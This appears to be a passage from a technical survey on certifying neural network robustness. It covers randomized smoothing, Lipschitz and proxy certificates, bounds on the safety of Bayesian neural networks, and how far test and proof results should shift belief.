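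Neither method gives a bound. Jones and colleagues provide no uncertainty intervals, and they checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Even if that holds, a rare kind of query can make the forecast wrong. For example, if a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a phrase that occurs in one query per million, a test with 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of including the phrase, and the elicitation probabilities of the other queries may not reveal the problem.

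## Randomized smoothing

Statistics on a network's answers to noisy inputs do not show how close the nearest failure is, as the panda photograph illustrated. Randomized smoothing makes such statistics sufficient to guarantee a minimum distance by replacing the network's own answer with a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. A theorem converts the size of the majority into this distance, called the certified radius. Two other groups had already proved guarantees of this kind. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then established the largest radius that the vote alone can justify.

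### The theorem and its worst case

Let f be any classifier, here called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c for which P[f(x + noise) = c] is largest,

where the noise is Gaussian and independent, with standard deviation σ on every input value. Let p now stand for the probability of the winning class, A, and no longer for a violation probability. If p is above 1/2, then g returns A for every input whose straight-line distance from x is less than

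R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

For example, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R ≈ 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. If the runner-up class has probability at most q, the radius can be (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). Setting q = 1 − p, which is always a valid upper bound, gives the two-class form.

The noisy copies of x form a Gaussian cloud, and those of a point x′ at distance d from x form another. f returns A on a share p of the first cloud. To see why the theorem holds, we need to find the smallest share of the second cloud on which f could return A.

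Suppose an opponent designs f to make it as small as possible. The opponent has to give A a region with probability p under the first cloud, and should choose the points that are much likelier under the first cloud than under the second. The ratio of the two densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction from x to x′. The best region for the opponent is therefore a half-space, which is everything on the near side of a plane perpendicular to that direction. (Statisticians know this argument as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.)

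The plane lies at distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x, and x′ is closer to it by d. A's share of the second cloud is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

which exceeds 1/2 exactly when d < σ·Φ⁻¹(p). In the example, the lowest possible share falls from 99% at x to 91% at distance 0.5, 63% at distance 1 and 50% at distance 1.16.

This formula gives a guaranteed lower bound on the smoothed classifier's distance to the nearest change of decision, whereas Ford and colleagues could use it only as an estimate for an ordinary network. The theorem holds without any assumption about f, so the network can have any size and architecture. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone, because for every longer perturbation, some base classifier with the same p has a smoothed version that changes its decision.

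### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large neural network, so the certificate relies on a sample. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most frequent class.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often it returns that class.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower limit on p with confidence 1 − δ.
4. If the limit is above 1/2, return the class and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

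Step 2 needs fresh copies because reusing those from step 1 would overstate the probability of a class that led the first vote by luck. Even if step 1 guesses the wrong class, the limit exceeds 1/2 with probability at most δ, because that class has a true probability of at most 1/2.

With σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit on p is 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993, and the radius is 0.5 × 3.81 = 1.91. If 99% agree, the limit is 0.98899 and the radius is about 1.15, almost as large as if p were known to be 0.99.

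The number of samples caps the certified radius, because the best possible result is a unanimous vote. A unanimous vote in a sample of this size is still consistent with 7 copies in 100,000 getting a different label. So even a classifier that returns the same class for every input, whose true radius is infinite, gets a certified radius of only 1.91.

| Noisy copies | Lower limit on p if all agree | Largest radius for σ = 0.5 |
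| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 2.17 |

Doubling σ doubles every radius in the table, but noisier images are harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues tested their smoothed classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its accuracy fell from 67% with σ = 0.25 to 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1.

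### Two probabilities, and two classifiers

The probabilities p and δ have different roles. p measures how consistently the base classifier answers under the noise used to define the smoothed classifier. A class with p = 0.6 wins the exact vote as surely as one with p = 0.99, but its radius is 0.13 instead of 1.16. The theorem covers every perturbation within the radius, including those an attacker chooses.

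The certificate's failure chance δ is the chance that an unlucky sample makes the lower limit on p too high and the radius therefore too large. Even with δ set to one in a billion, the unanimous vote still certifies a radius of 1.77.

The theorem applies to the exact vote, but a program has to estimate the vote from a sample each time. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may be able to reduce A's share to barely above half, and the program will then usually abstain. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius to leave a margin. In the case of 99% agreement, A keeps at least 70% of the vote within distance 0.88, so 1,000 noisy copies are practically always enough to identify A.

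The base network itself gets no guarantee. It may label 99% of the noisy copies correctly and still misclassify an image at distance 0.02. Anyone who runs it just once per input, to save time, loses the protection. The obvious reply is to deploy the smoothed classifier, which is feasible even for a network that the user can only query. The user then pays with more computation and usually with some accuracy. (Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic can also invalidate a certificate.)

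### Certified accuracy since 2019

Researchers compare methods by certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the highest certified accuracies for smoothing. CIFAR-10, the other dataset in the table, contains 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes.

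| Dataset and radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 61% | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 22% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The 2025 ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, so each has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. In the 2019 results, Cohen and colleagues list σ = 0.5 as the noise level for the 19% at radius 2, but the largest radius they could certify at that level with 100,000 samples is 1.91. The 19% probably comes from σ = 1.

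Much of the improvement comes from a denoiser. An ordinary network does badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Later researchers put a diffusion model in front of the classifier. Diffusion models are networks trained to remove noise, and many image generators are based on them. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together form another base classifier. But the denoiser sometimes estimates the noise incorrectly and returns a distorted image. Hedayatnia and colleagues search for noise that makes these distortions especially misleading and train the classifier on the resulting images.

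Part of the CIFAR-10 progress in the table had already been made by 2019, when Salman and colleagues reached 74.9% at radius 0.25 and 63.4% at radius 0.5 by training on adversarial examples crafted against the smoothed classifier. Both figures are slightly above those of Hedayatnia and colleagues. The clear gain since then is at larger radii, with 46.6% at radius 1 compared with Salman's 39.6%.

### The cost per image

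Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card. Predicting without a certificate requires far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of images.

Denoisers can make certification much slower. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) report that DensePure, which runs a diffusion model for many steps on each noisy copy of an image, took 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet image. They trained a single network to denoise and classify in one pass, which reduced computation by a factor of 85 on average compared with earlier diffusion-based smoothing. Certification still needs thousands of passes per image.

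Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, try to avoid those passes. Their method runs the network once and approximates all but its last layer by a linear function around the input. Gaussian noise then produces approximately Gaussian class scores, whose mean and covariance the program can calculate. A formula called the Laplace bridge converts these into a distribution over class probabilities. The program samples from this distribution, which is very fast, and counts how often class A has the highest probability. It then puts the Clopper–Pearson limit into the usual radius formula. Lin and colleagues report that certification takes nearly ten times less computation on standard hardware and is up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

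They also offer a theoretical justification of the certificates, but the linear approximation is a serious weakness because it is accurate only for small noise. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 13.9, and the network may behave differently that far from the input. The confidence limit covers the error from sampling the approximate distribution but not the error of the approximation. If this method and ordinary smoothing disagree about the same network and noise level, ordinary smoothing's count over real noisy copies is better evidence.

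### Small changes to every pixel

The certified radius R is a straight-line distance. Cohen and colleagues illustrate its size on the 0–255 brightness scale, where a perturbation of length 1 can change one value by 255, 100 values by about 25 or 1,000 values by about 8. An attacker who changes all n values equally can change each by at most R/√n. A radius of 1 allows two thirds of a brightness step per value for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, compared with 4.6 steps for a CIFAR-10 image.

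An attacker who may change every value by up to 8 steps can produce a perturbation of length 12.2 on ImageNet. To certify that radius with 100,000 samples, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. The radius is already the best possible for Gaussian noise if only p is known, even for a perturbation that changes every value equally, so a different formula can't improve it.

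Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images tolerate more noise. A 224-by-224 image has 16 pixels for each one in a 56-by-56 version. Averaging those 16 pixels, whose noise is independent, divides the noise by four, so the larger image can withstand four times the σ and get four times the radius. But √n is also four times as large, so the permitted change per value stays the same. Higher resolution therefore need not make pixel-wise guarantees worse, but it doesn't make them better. In practice, researchers use about the same noise levels on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so they give up much of the potential gain in radius.

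### Smoothing as a Lipschitz constraint

Soon after the 2019 theorem, researchers found another way to prove it. Define a score

s(x) = Φ⁻¹(P[f(x + noise) = A]).

For any f, this score s changes by at most d/σ when the input moves a distance d, which means that s is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ. Class A keeps its majority as long as s is positive, so the input has to move at least σ·s(x) before the decision can change. This distance is again the certified radius.

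Smoothing limits how steeply the score can change, and the designer sets the limit by choosing σ. Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound already have such a limit and provide a certificate in a single pass, without a δ. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compares the two kinds of certificate on the same network, which labels every pixel of an image. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples to give better certificates, and was then about 2,000 times slower.

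The Lipschitz proof also allows the noise level σ to vary between inputs. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses one smoothed classifier to choose σ and a second to label the image. The label is guaranteed not to change while the input stays within both certified radii, and the probability that this guarantee fails is at most the sum of the two certificates' failure probabilities. The method beat the previous best variable-noise method for most radii.

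Fixed noise was often better still. On ImageNet, a classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 certified more images than the variable method at every reported radius up to 1.5, with 52.4% against 48.0% at radius 1. At radius 2 it certified none, because 10,000 samples are too few to certify a radius above 1.60 at that noise level. The variable method certified 17% at radius 2, but a classifier with σ fixed at 1 certified 24%. Variable noise therefore suits users who need one classifier for both small and large radii.

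Randomized smoothing can also be applied to inputs other than images. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) treat the whole training set as part of the input. They train many networks on random, noisy subsets and take the majority vote. The resulting certificate covers attacks that alter both the test image and a limited number of training examples.

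### Predictors with several possible answers

Some networks give random outputs by design. For example, a traffic network may predict on some runs that an oncoming car will turn left at once, and on others that it will wait. Smoothing usually averages numerical predictions, and the average of these two is a car stopped halfway through its turn, which matches neither prediction.

*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups the outputs for the noisy copies into clusters. The method discards extreme values within each cluster and averages the rest. The final prediction is one of these averages, drawn at random with probability proportional to the size of its cluster.

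The guarantee again comes from the half-space formula. Suppose there is one cluster and 90% of noisy predictions fall in a certain box. If an attacker moves the input by σ/2, at least Φ(1.28 − 0.5) = 78% still do. If the predictions for 100 noisy copies are averaged after discarding up to 30 extreme values at each end, the average lies in the box whenever no more than 30 predictions fall outside it, which happens with probability of about 98%. With several clusters, the calculation must also account for changes in their sizes. The guarantee holds for every input within the radius, but it is probabilistic, so a single prediction may still fall outside the box.

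In a test of a controller for a drone that could take different routes around obstacles, clustering reduced collisions by 90% compared with the best earlier smoothing method. On data from a driving simulator, the predictions were 27% closer to the true distribution by a standard measure. Both figures are experimental results and are separate from the certified bounds.

### Proxy certificates: a guarantee on average

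In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) save computation by giving up the guarantee for each input. Their proxy certificate is a quick test, such as whether the network's highest class score on one noisy copy of the input exceeds a threshold. A false approval occurs when the proxy approves a prediction that an attacker has changed. They use a held-out sample of inputs to set the threshold so that false approvals make up at most, say, 5% of future inputs. Like the conformal guarantees described earlier, this guarantee holds on average over inputs and possible held-out samples.

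The held-out inputs have not been attacked, but future inputs may be, so the method uses the smoothing formula to bound how much an attack can raise the rate. With σ = 0.5 and perturbations of length up to 0.14, the method keeps the rate on noisy held-out inputs below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5) = 2.7%. An attacker can then raise it to at most 5%.

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet at this radius. The pass counts include 50 passes to determine the label by vote.

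| Method | Inputs certified or approved | Network passes per image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Proxy, then smoothing if the proxy rejects | 72.4% | 829 |

The proxy alone saves the most, but its 5% limit on false approvals is a share of all inputs. If it approves 56% of them, up to 9% of its approvals could be false. The guarantee also assumes that the images, before an attacker alters them, come from the same distribution as the held-out sample. An attacker who can choose which images to submit could pick those on which the proxy fails, and the 5% limit would no longer apply.

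## Bayesian neural networks: the probability that a sampled network is robust

Randomized smoothing adds noise to the input and leaves the weights alone. In a Bayesian neural network, the weights themselves are random. Ordinary training settles on one value for every weight, although many other settings would fit the training data about as well. A Bayesian neural network keeps all the settings and gives each a probability. The designer chooses a prior, which is a distribution over the weights before any data, and Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior:

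p(w | data) ∝ p(data | w) · p(w).

Here w stands for all the weights together, ∝ means "proportional to", and p(data | w) measures how well the network with weights w predicts the training labels. To classify an image, the program usually draws several sets of weights from the posterior, runs the resulting networks and averages their class probabilities. If the data leave the answer open, the drawn networks disagree and the average is uncertain. (Engineers also use Bayesian neural networks as models of a controller's environment.)

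Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a network of useful size, so designers approximate it. Variational inference searches for the closest distribution of a simple form, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo generates a long sequence of weight settings whose distribution approaches the posterior. Monte Carlo dropout switches neurons off at random each time the network runs.

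### A robust draw and a robust average

Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, distinguish two notions of robustness. Let T be a set of inputs, usually a perturbation ball. The robustness probability is

P_safe = P[for all x in T, the output of network w at x is safe], with w drawn from the posterior.

The other notion concerns the decision the program makes after averaging over the posterior. This decision is robust if it is safe for all x in T, which is either true or false.

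Suppose a network has a single weight w and output w·x, where w is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25. The input x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and an output is safe if it is at least 0.5. The smallest input is the hardest case, so a sampled network is safe on the whole input set exactly when 0.9w ≥ 0.5, or w ≥ 0.556. The probability of this is Φ((1 − 0.556)/0.25) ≈ 0.96. The output averaged over w is x, which is at least 0.9, so the averaged decision is robust on the whole set.

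The average can fail to be robust even when the robustness probability is high. Suppose there are two classes, and 96% of the drawn networks give "stop sign" a probability of 51% throughout the ball, while the rest give it zero. Then P_safe is 0.96, but the average probability of "stop sign" is 0.96 × 0.51 ≈ 0.49, so the averaged decision is wrong. The average can also be robust when P_safe is zero. This happens in the earlier example with 100 patches if every network is confident in its answers.

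Which of the two matters depends on how the system uses the posterior. If a manufacturer draws one network and installs it in a device, the relevant measure is P_safe, the chance that this network has no adversarial example in T. If the system averages many draws for every input, the averaged decision matters. The proof covers the exact average, but a program can average only finitely many draws, so its answer may differ, much as a sampled vote may differ from the exact vote in randomized smoothing.

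### Adding up boxes of safe weights

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, compute a guaranteed lower bound on P_safe. Their method searches the space of weights for regions in which every network is safe:

1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it by letting each weight vary in proportion to its spread.
3. Pass the intervals for the weights and the inputs through the network together, using bound propagation.
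4. If all possible outputs are safe, keep the box. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat, make the kept boxes disjoint and add up their posterior probabilities.

In the single-weight example, the box [0.75, 1.25] gives outputs between 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 and 1.25 × 1.1 = 1.375, so it is safe. It holds 68.3% of the posterior. The boxes [0.6, 0.75] and [1.25, 1.75] are also safe and hold another 10.4% and 15.7%. Together, the three boxes prove that P_safe is at least 0.94. The boxes must not overlap, or the method would count some weights twice. For instance, [0.75, 1.25] and [0.6, 1.1] are both safe, but their probabilities add up to 1.28.

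The random draws only determine which boxes the program tries, so the bound has no failure probability δ. The 2025 paper adds an upper bound from boxes of unsafe weights. One bad input makes a network unsafe. At x = 0.9, every weight between 0.3 and 0.5 gives an output of at most 0.45, so the whole box is unsafe. It holds 2.0% of the posterior, so P_safe lies between 0.94 and 0.98.

Boxes can also bound the averaged class probabilities. If disjoint boxes contain 90% of the posterior probability and every network in them assigns "stop sign" a probability of at least 70% throughout T, the average is at least 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, even if all other networks assign it zero.

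### The trouble with a hundred thousand weights

If the weights are independent Gaussians, the probability that they all fall inside a box is the product of one probability per weight. A network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons that classifies handwritten digits has about 102,000 weights. For this network, a box around the posterior mean holds the following share of the posterior.

| Distance from the mean to each side | Share of the posterior in the box |
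| --- | --- |
| 3 standard deviations | less than 10⁻¹¹⁹ |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.2% |
| 4.5 standard deviations | 50% |
| 5 standard deviations | 94% |

A box that is slightly too narrow is therefore useless, while a wide one loosens bound propagation and may fail the safety check. Adding boxes does not help much either, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of weights (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024, *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*).

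They also found an error in the program behind the 2020 results. It combined each weight's intervals from all the safe boxes before multiplying the probabilities across weights. If two standard Gaussian weights have the safe boxes [−1, 0] × [−1, 0] and [0, 1] × [0, 1], the boxes hold 23% of the posterior, but the program would report 47% because it also counts the two mixed combinations, which have not been proven safe. With n weights, it can count 2ⁿ combinations when only two have been proven safe. The method is correct, but the bounds published in 2020 are too high. For a network with two layers of 512 neurons, the paper reported a bound within 5% of an estimate from sampled networks. After correcting the error, Batten and colleagues obtained an average bound of 22% for that network.

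Their own method starts with a small safe box and enlarges it step by step until bound propagation can no longer prove it safe. A refined version uses the gradient of the output to extend the box further in directions that seem to lead away from the safety limit. On one photograph, this raised the lower bound on P_safe from 36.5% to 97.8%. The table gives average lower bounds for digit images, with the same number of bound-propagation runs for each method.

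| Hidden layers × neurons | Weights (approx.) | Largest change per pixel | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | Growing boxes with gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 128 | 102,000 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| 1 × 512 | 407,000 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| 2 × 50 | 42,000 | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| 2 × 150 | 142,000 | 0.001 | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| 2 × 512 | 670,000 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
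| 2 × 1,024 | 1.9 million | 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The gains are large for one hidden layer and small for two wide ones. A change of 0.001 is also a quarter of the smallest brightness step an ordinary digital image can record. For a convolutional network that classifies small colour photographs, the best bound was 35.6%, even with the image unchanged. This bound therefore limits how often a sampled network misclassifies the original photograph and does not establish robustness.

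Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) make much larger claims for fixed boxes in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, a preprint of the 2025 paper. They divided the input space of an aircraft collision-avoidance system into 1.8 million regions, and they report that P_safe exceeds 0.98 in 74% of the regions and is below 0.05 in 21%. These results do not fit the settings they describe, five boxes that extend 2.5 standard deviations to each side. Even if the networks had only 1,000 weights (the preprint gives about 5,000), five such boxes could hold at most 0.002% of the posterior, which is too little to prove either that P_safe exceeds 0.98 or that it is below 0.05.

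The preprint's traffic-sign experiment has the same problem. It reports a certified averaged decision for 53.8% of 250 images, using three boxes of 3 standard deviations for a network with 471,000 weights. The 2025 version reports useful bounds on the averaged decision for 128-by-128-pixel chest X-rays. Judging such a result requires knowing what share of the posterior the boxes contain.

### Drawing networks and verifying each one

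The difficulty with boxes disappears if a statistical guarantee is enough. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, draw weights from the posterior, verify the resulting ordinary network on the whole of T, and repeat. The share of networks that pass is an estimate of P_safe. To keep the error within 0.075 with a failure chance of 0.075, the method needs at most

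ln(2/0.075) / (2 × 0.075²) ≈ 292 draws,

however many weights the network has. It stops earlier if the share is close to zero or one. A failure chance of 7.5% is high for a safety claim, but reducing it to 0.1% takes only 676 draws.

Verifying each sampled network takes the most computation. Cardelli and colleagues did this for a network with 512 hidden neurons that distinguishes the digits 1 and 7, and they let only a small part of each image vary. For larger networks, including a traffic-sign classifier with 4.3 million weights, they replaced the verifier with two known attacks. The result is the share of sampled networks that withstand those attacks, which may be well above P_safe.

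The two approaches nearly coincide for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which produces a finite list of networks. Suppose a verifier proves that 960 of 1,000 listed networks are robust and the other 40 are not. If the system draws its network from this list, P_safe is exactly 0.96. As an estimate of P_safe for the full posterior, 0.96 has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points at 99.9% confidence. Even that margin assumes independent draws, whereas successive networks in such a list are usually correlated.

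### Proofs about the average

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, argue that a guarantee should cover the averaged prediction, because Bayesian neural networks normally predict by averaging. The distribution of activations in one layer determines the distribution in the next, so an exact calculation would have to follow these distributions through the network. Their method instead replaces the links between layers with penalties for violating them, so that it can maximise over each layer separately. The penalty can be any function of the layer's activations, which they call a functional multiplier. Every choice of penalties gives a valid upper bound on the worst violation of the specification. For specifications about an average, the best choice gives the exact value.

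Suppose a random layer outputs a number h between 0 and 1 whose average is at least 0.9, and we need an upper limit on the average of e^(−h). If we consider only the worst value, h = 0, the limit is 1. With the price 0.632h, we can write

E[e^(−h)] = E[e^(−h) + 0.632h] − 0.632·E[h] ≤ 1 − 0.632 × 0.9 ≈ 0.43,

because e^(−h) + 0.632h is never above 1 in this range. The price brings in what we know about the average without requiring the whole distribution.

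Berrada and colleagues used linear Lagrange multipliers to certify the averaged decision of the digit networks from the 2020 paper. The share of images certified rose from 60.2% with linear bound propagation to 74.6% with their method for one layer of 512 neurons, from 79.6% to 87.4% for two layers of 512, and from 39.4% to 42.4% for two layers of 1,024. The running time rose from about 17 seconds to about nine minutes.

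The method requires bounded weights, so it truncates every Gaussian at three standard deviations. This removes only 0.27% of the distribution of a single weight, but with 102,000 weights, the probability that a draw from the original posterior falls within all the bounds is below 10⁻¹¹⁹. The proof therefore covers the network with truncated weights and implies practically nothing about the original one. A designer can make the proof apply to the deployed network by deploying the truncated version.

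They also tested whether dropout networks stay unsure about images from unfamiliar classes, even after small changes to the images. For the largest network, with 11.8 million neurons, the guaranteed detection score rose from 0% to 29.5%. Random guessing scores 50% on this measure, so the guarantee is still too weak to be useful.

*BNN-DP* (Adams, Patane and colleagues, 2023) also bounds averaged predictions, but it does not bound P_safe. It works backwards from the output and bounds the expected result as a function of each layer's activations, so it never divides the space of weights into boxes. In the single-weight example, it can average over w directly and obtain x ≥ 0.9. The three boxes give no lower bound on the average output, because they leave 5.6% of the posterior uncovered and a Gaussian weight can be arbitrarily negative. Adams and colleagues report improvements of up to four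 orders of magnitude in both tightness and speed.

### Are Bayesian neural networks robust by nature?

Some researchers expected Bayesian neural networks to resist attacks without special training. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Wicker and colleagues, 2020) gives a theoretical argument for this. Real images occupy a thin surface in the space of possible pixel values, and the training data do not determine how a network behaves off that surface. An ordinary network may have a steep slope there, which an attacker can follow. Networks drawn from the posterior have different slopes, which cancel out when averaged. If the data are unlimited, the network is infinitely wide and the posterior is exact, the slopes cancel completely, so an attack that follows the average slope gets no useful direction.

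Real networks meet none of these conditions. A slope of zero at one point also doesn't rule out an adversarial example nearby. For example, the score 1 − 100t² has zero slope at t = 0 but is negative once t exceeds 0.1. An attacker who starts from a slightly different point, or who tries inputs without using slopes, can still find the adversarial example.

In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues tested the claim that Bayesian neural networks are naturally robust. Fairly simple attacks succeeded against the networks' averaged predictions, including those of networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The attacks also defeated systems that use the network's uncertainty to detect altered images. The researchers traced earlier reports of natural robustness to conceptual and experimental errors. Their results refute the general claim for networks as people train them in practice,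 but do not contradict the theorem about the ideal limit.

Batten and colleagues nevertheless describe natural resilience as a key strength of Bayesian neural networks. In their tests, an attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.05 reduced the accuracy of the 2020 network with two layers of 512 neurons from 82% to 2%. Two networks with more widely spread weights did better, and one of them, with two layers of 50 neurons, fell only from 96% to 70%. But these networks also differed in size and training, and the tests included no ordinary networks for comparison. The 2020 networks are weak evidence for or against that resilience, because their weights have standard deviations of about 0.00001, which makes them almost ordinary networks.

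### Which posterior the guarantee covers

All these methods analyse the approximate posterior the designer computed. If the true posterior in the single-weight example has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.25, the true P_safe is 0.81, not 0.96. If an approximation narrows the standard deviation to 0.1, the computed P_safe is almost exactly 1, even though the data are the same. The averaged output is at least 0.9 in all three cases, but it would change if the approximation got the mean wrong.

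Cardelli and colleagues found such differences in practice when they trained the same architecture with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, variational inference and dropout. The three versions had similar accuracy. As the perturbation grew, the estimated robustness probability dropped abruptly from 1 to 0 for the dropout version, as it would for a single ordinary network, but fell gradually for the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo version. Cardelli and colleagues suggest that dropout underestimates the uncertainty about the weights.

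A correct bound on P_safe still holds for a system that draws its weights from the approximate posterior. But the bound alone does not justify being 96% confident, given the data, that some fixed network is robust. That confidence would require an accurate posterior, and even an exact posterior depends on the prior and on the assumed relation between weights and labels. Berrada and colleagues warn that a poor model of the uncertainty can make a system look more reliable than it is, with potentially catastrophic results in safety-critical uses.

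## What a verification result should make us believe

A posterior over weights expresses uncertainty about which network fits the training data. Someone assessing a single finished network is instead uncertain about its violation probability p. Bayes' rule combines a prior over p with evidence from tests and proofs to give a degree of belief about p.

### Belief after clean tests

Suppose the assessor starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After n clean tests, the posterior density is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of passing them all. Integrating from ε to 1 gives

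P[p > ε, given n clean tests] = (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹.

With 6,905 clean tests and ε = 0.001, the posterior probability is 0.000998. The zero-failure rule gives almost the same number for δ, but δ describes the test procedure, whereas the posterior is a probability about the particular network and is valid only for someone who accepts the prior.

The uniform prior is hard to defend. It gives a probability of one half to networks that fail on more than every second input, and no probability to p being exactly zero. Other priors can lead to very different conclusions. Imagine a developer whose networks have p = 0 in 1% of cases and p just above 0.001 in the other 99%. A bad network passes 6,905 tests with probability 0.001, so among the networks that pass, the share of bad ones is

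0.99 × 0.001 / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 9%.

The test has 99.9% confidence, yet nearly one certificate in eleven is false.

Now suppose an assessor gives equal probability to p = 0 and p = 0.0001. A network with p = 0.0001 passes all 6,905 tests about half the time, so passing them raises the probability of p = 0 only from 0.50 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) ≈ 0.67. Raising it to 0.99 takes about 46,000 passed tests. If the alternative were p = 0.01, about 460 would be enough.

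Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, call this alternative value the program's testability, the probability that it fails a test if it contains a fault. Clean tests are strong evidence that a program is faultless only if its testability is high. But one usually cannot show that a fault would cause failures at some minimum rate, as Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. This difficulty is extreme for neural networks. In the earlier flat-boundary example, failures are so rare that no feasible number of clean random tests would noticeably raise the probability that the perturbation ball contains none.

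### Belief after a proof

A correct proof would settle the matter, but the assessor only has a program's report that it found one, and verifiers have certified false statements. The report is therefore evidence too. Suppose a tool reports "verified" for 90% of the true properties it receives and for 1% of the false ones. These rates are invented. If the prior probability that the property holds is 0.6, the posterior is

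0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.01) ≈ 0.99.

With a prior of 0.05, the same report raises the probability to only 0.83. The report multiplies the odds that the property holds by 0.9/0.01 = 90. A second tool's report multiplies them by 90 again if its errors are independent of the first tool's.

| Prior probability | After one tool reports "verified" | After two independent tools do |
| --- | --- | --- |
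| 0.6 | 0.993 | 0.9999 |
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.998 |
| 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

Two verifiers are rarely independent. They may share a library, read the same wrongly converted network file, or round numbers the same way.

A reported proof can be strong evidence even if the tool misses most true properties. If the tool proves only 9% of true properties but certifies 0.1% of false ones, a reported proof also multiplies the odds that the property holds by 90. Incompleteness matters more when the tool reports no proof. With the original rates, the absence of a proof would lower a prior of 0.6 to 0.13. On a large network, however, the absence of a proof is weak evidence, because most tools run out of time whether or not the property holds.

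The rates also depend on the property being checked. A tool that errs only through rounding is far more likely to be wrong about a property that holds or fails by a tiny margin. An overall error rate from a contest may therefore be misleading for a particular network.

Even a correct proof is only as good as the specification. If an assessor is 99% sure that the property holds, and 90% sure that it rules out every dangerous failure, the probability that no dangerous failure exists is at least 89%, however the two doubts are related. (Doubt about a mathematical model of the environment enters in the same way.)

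### Possible perfection

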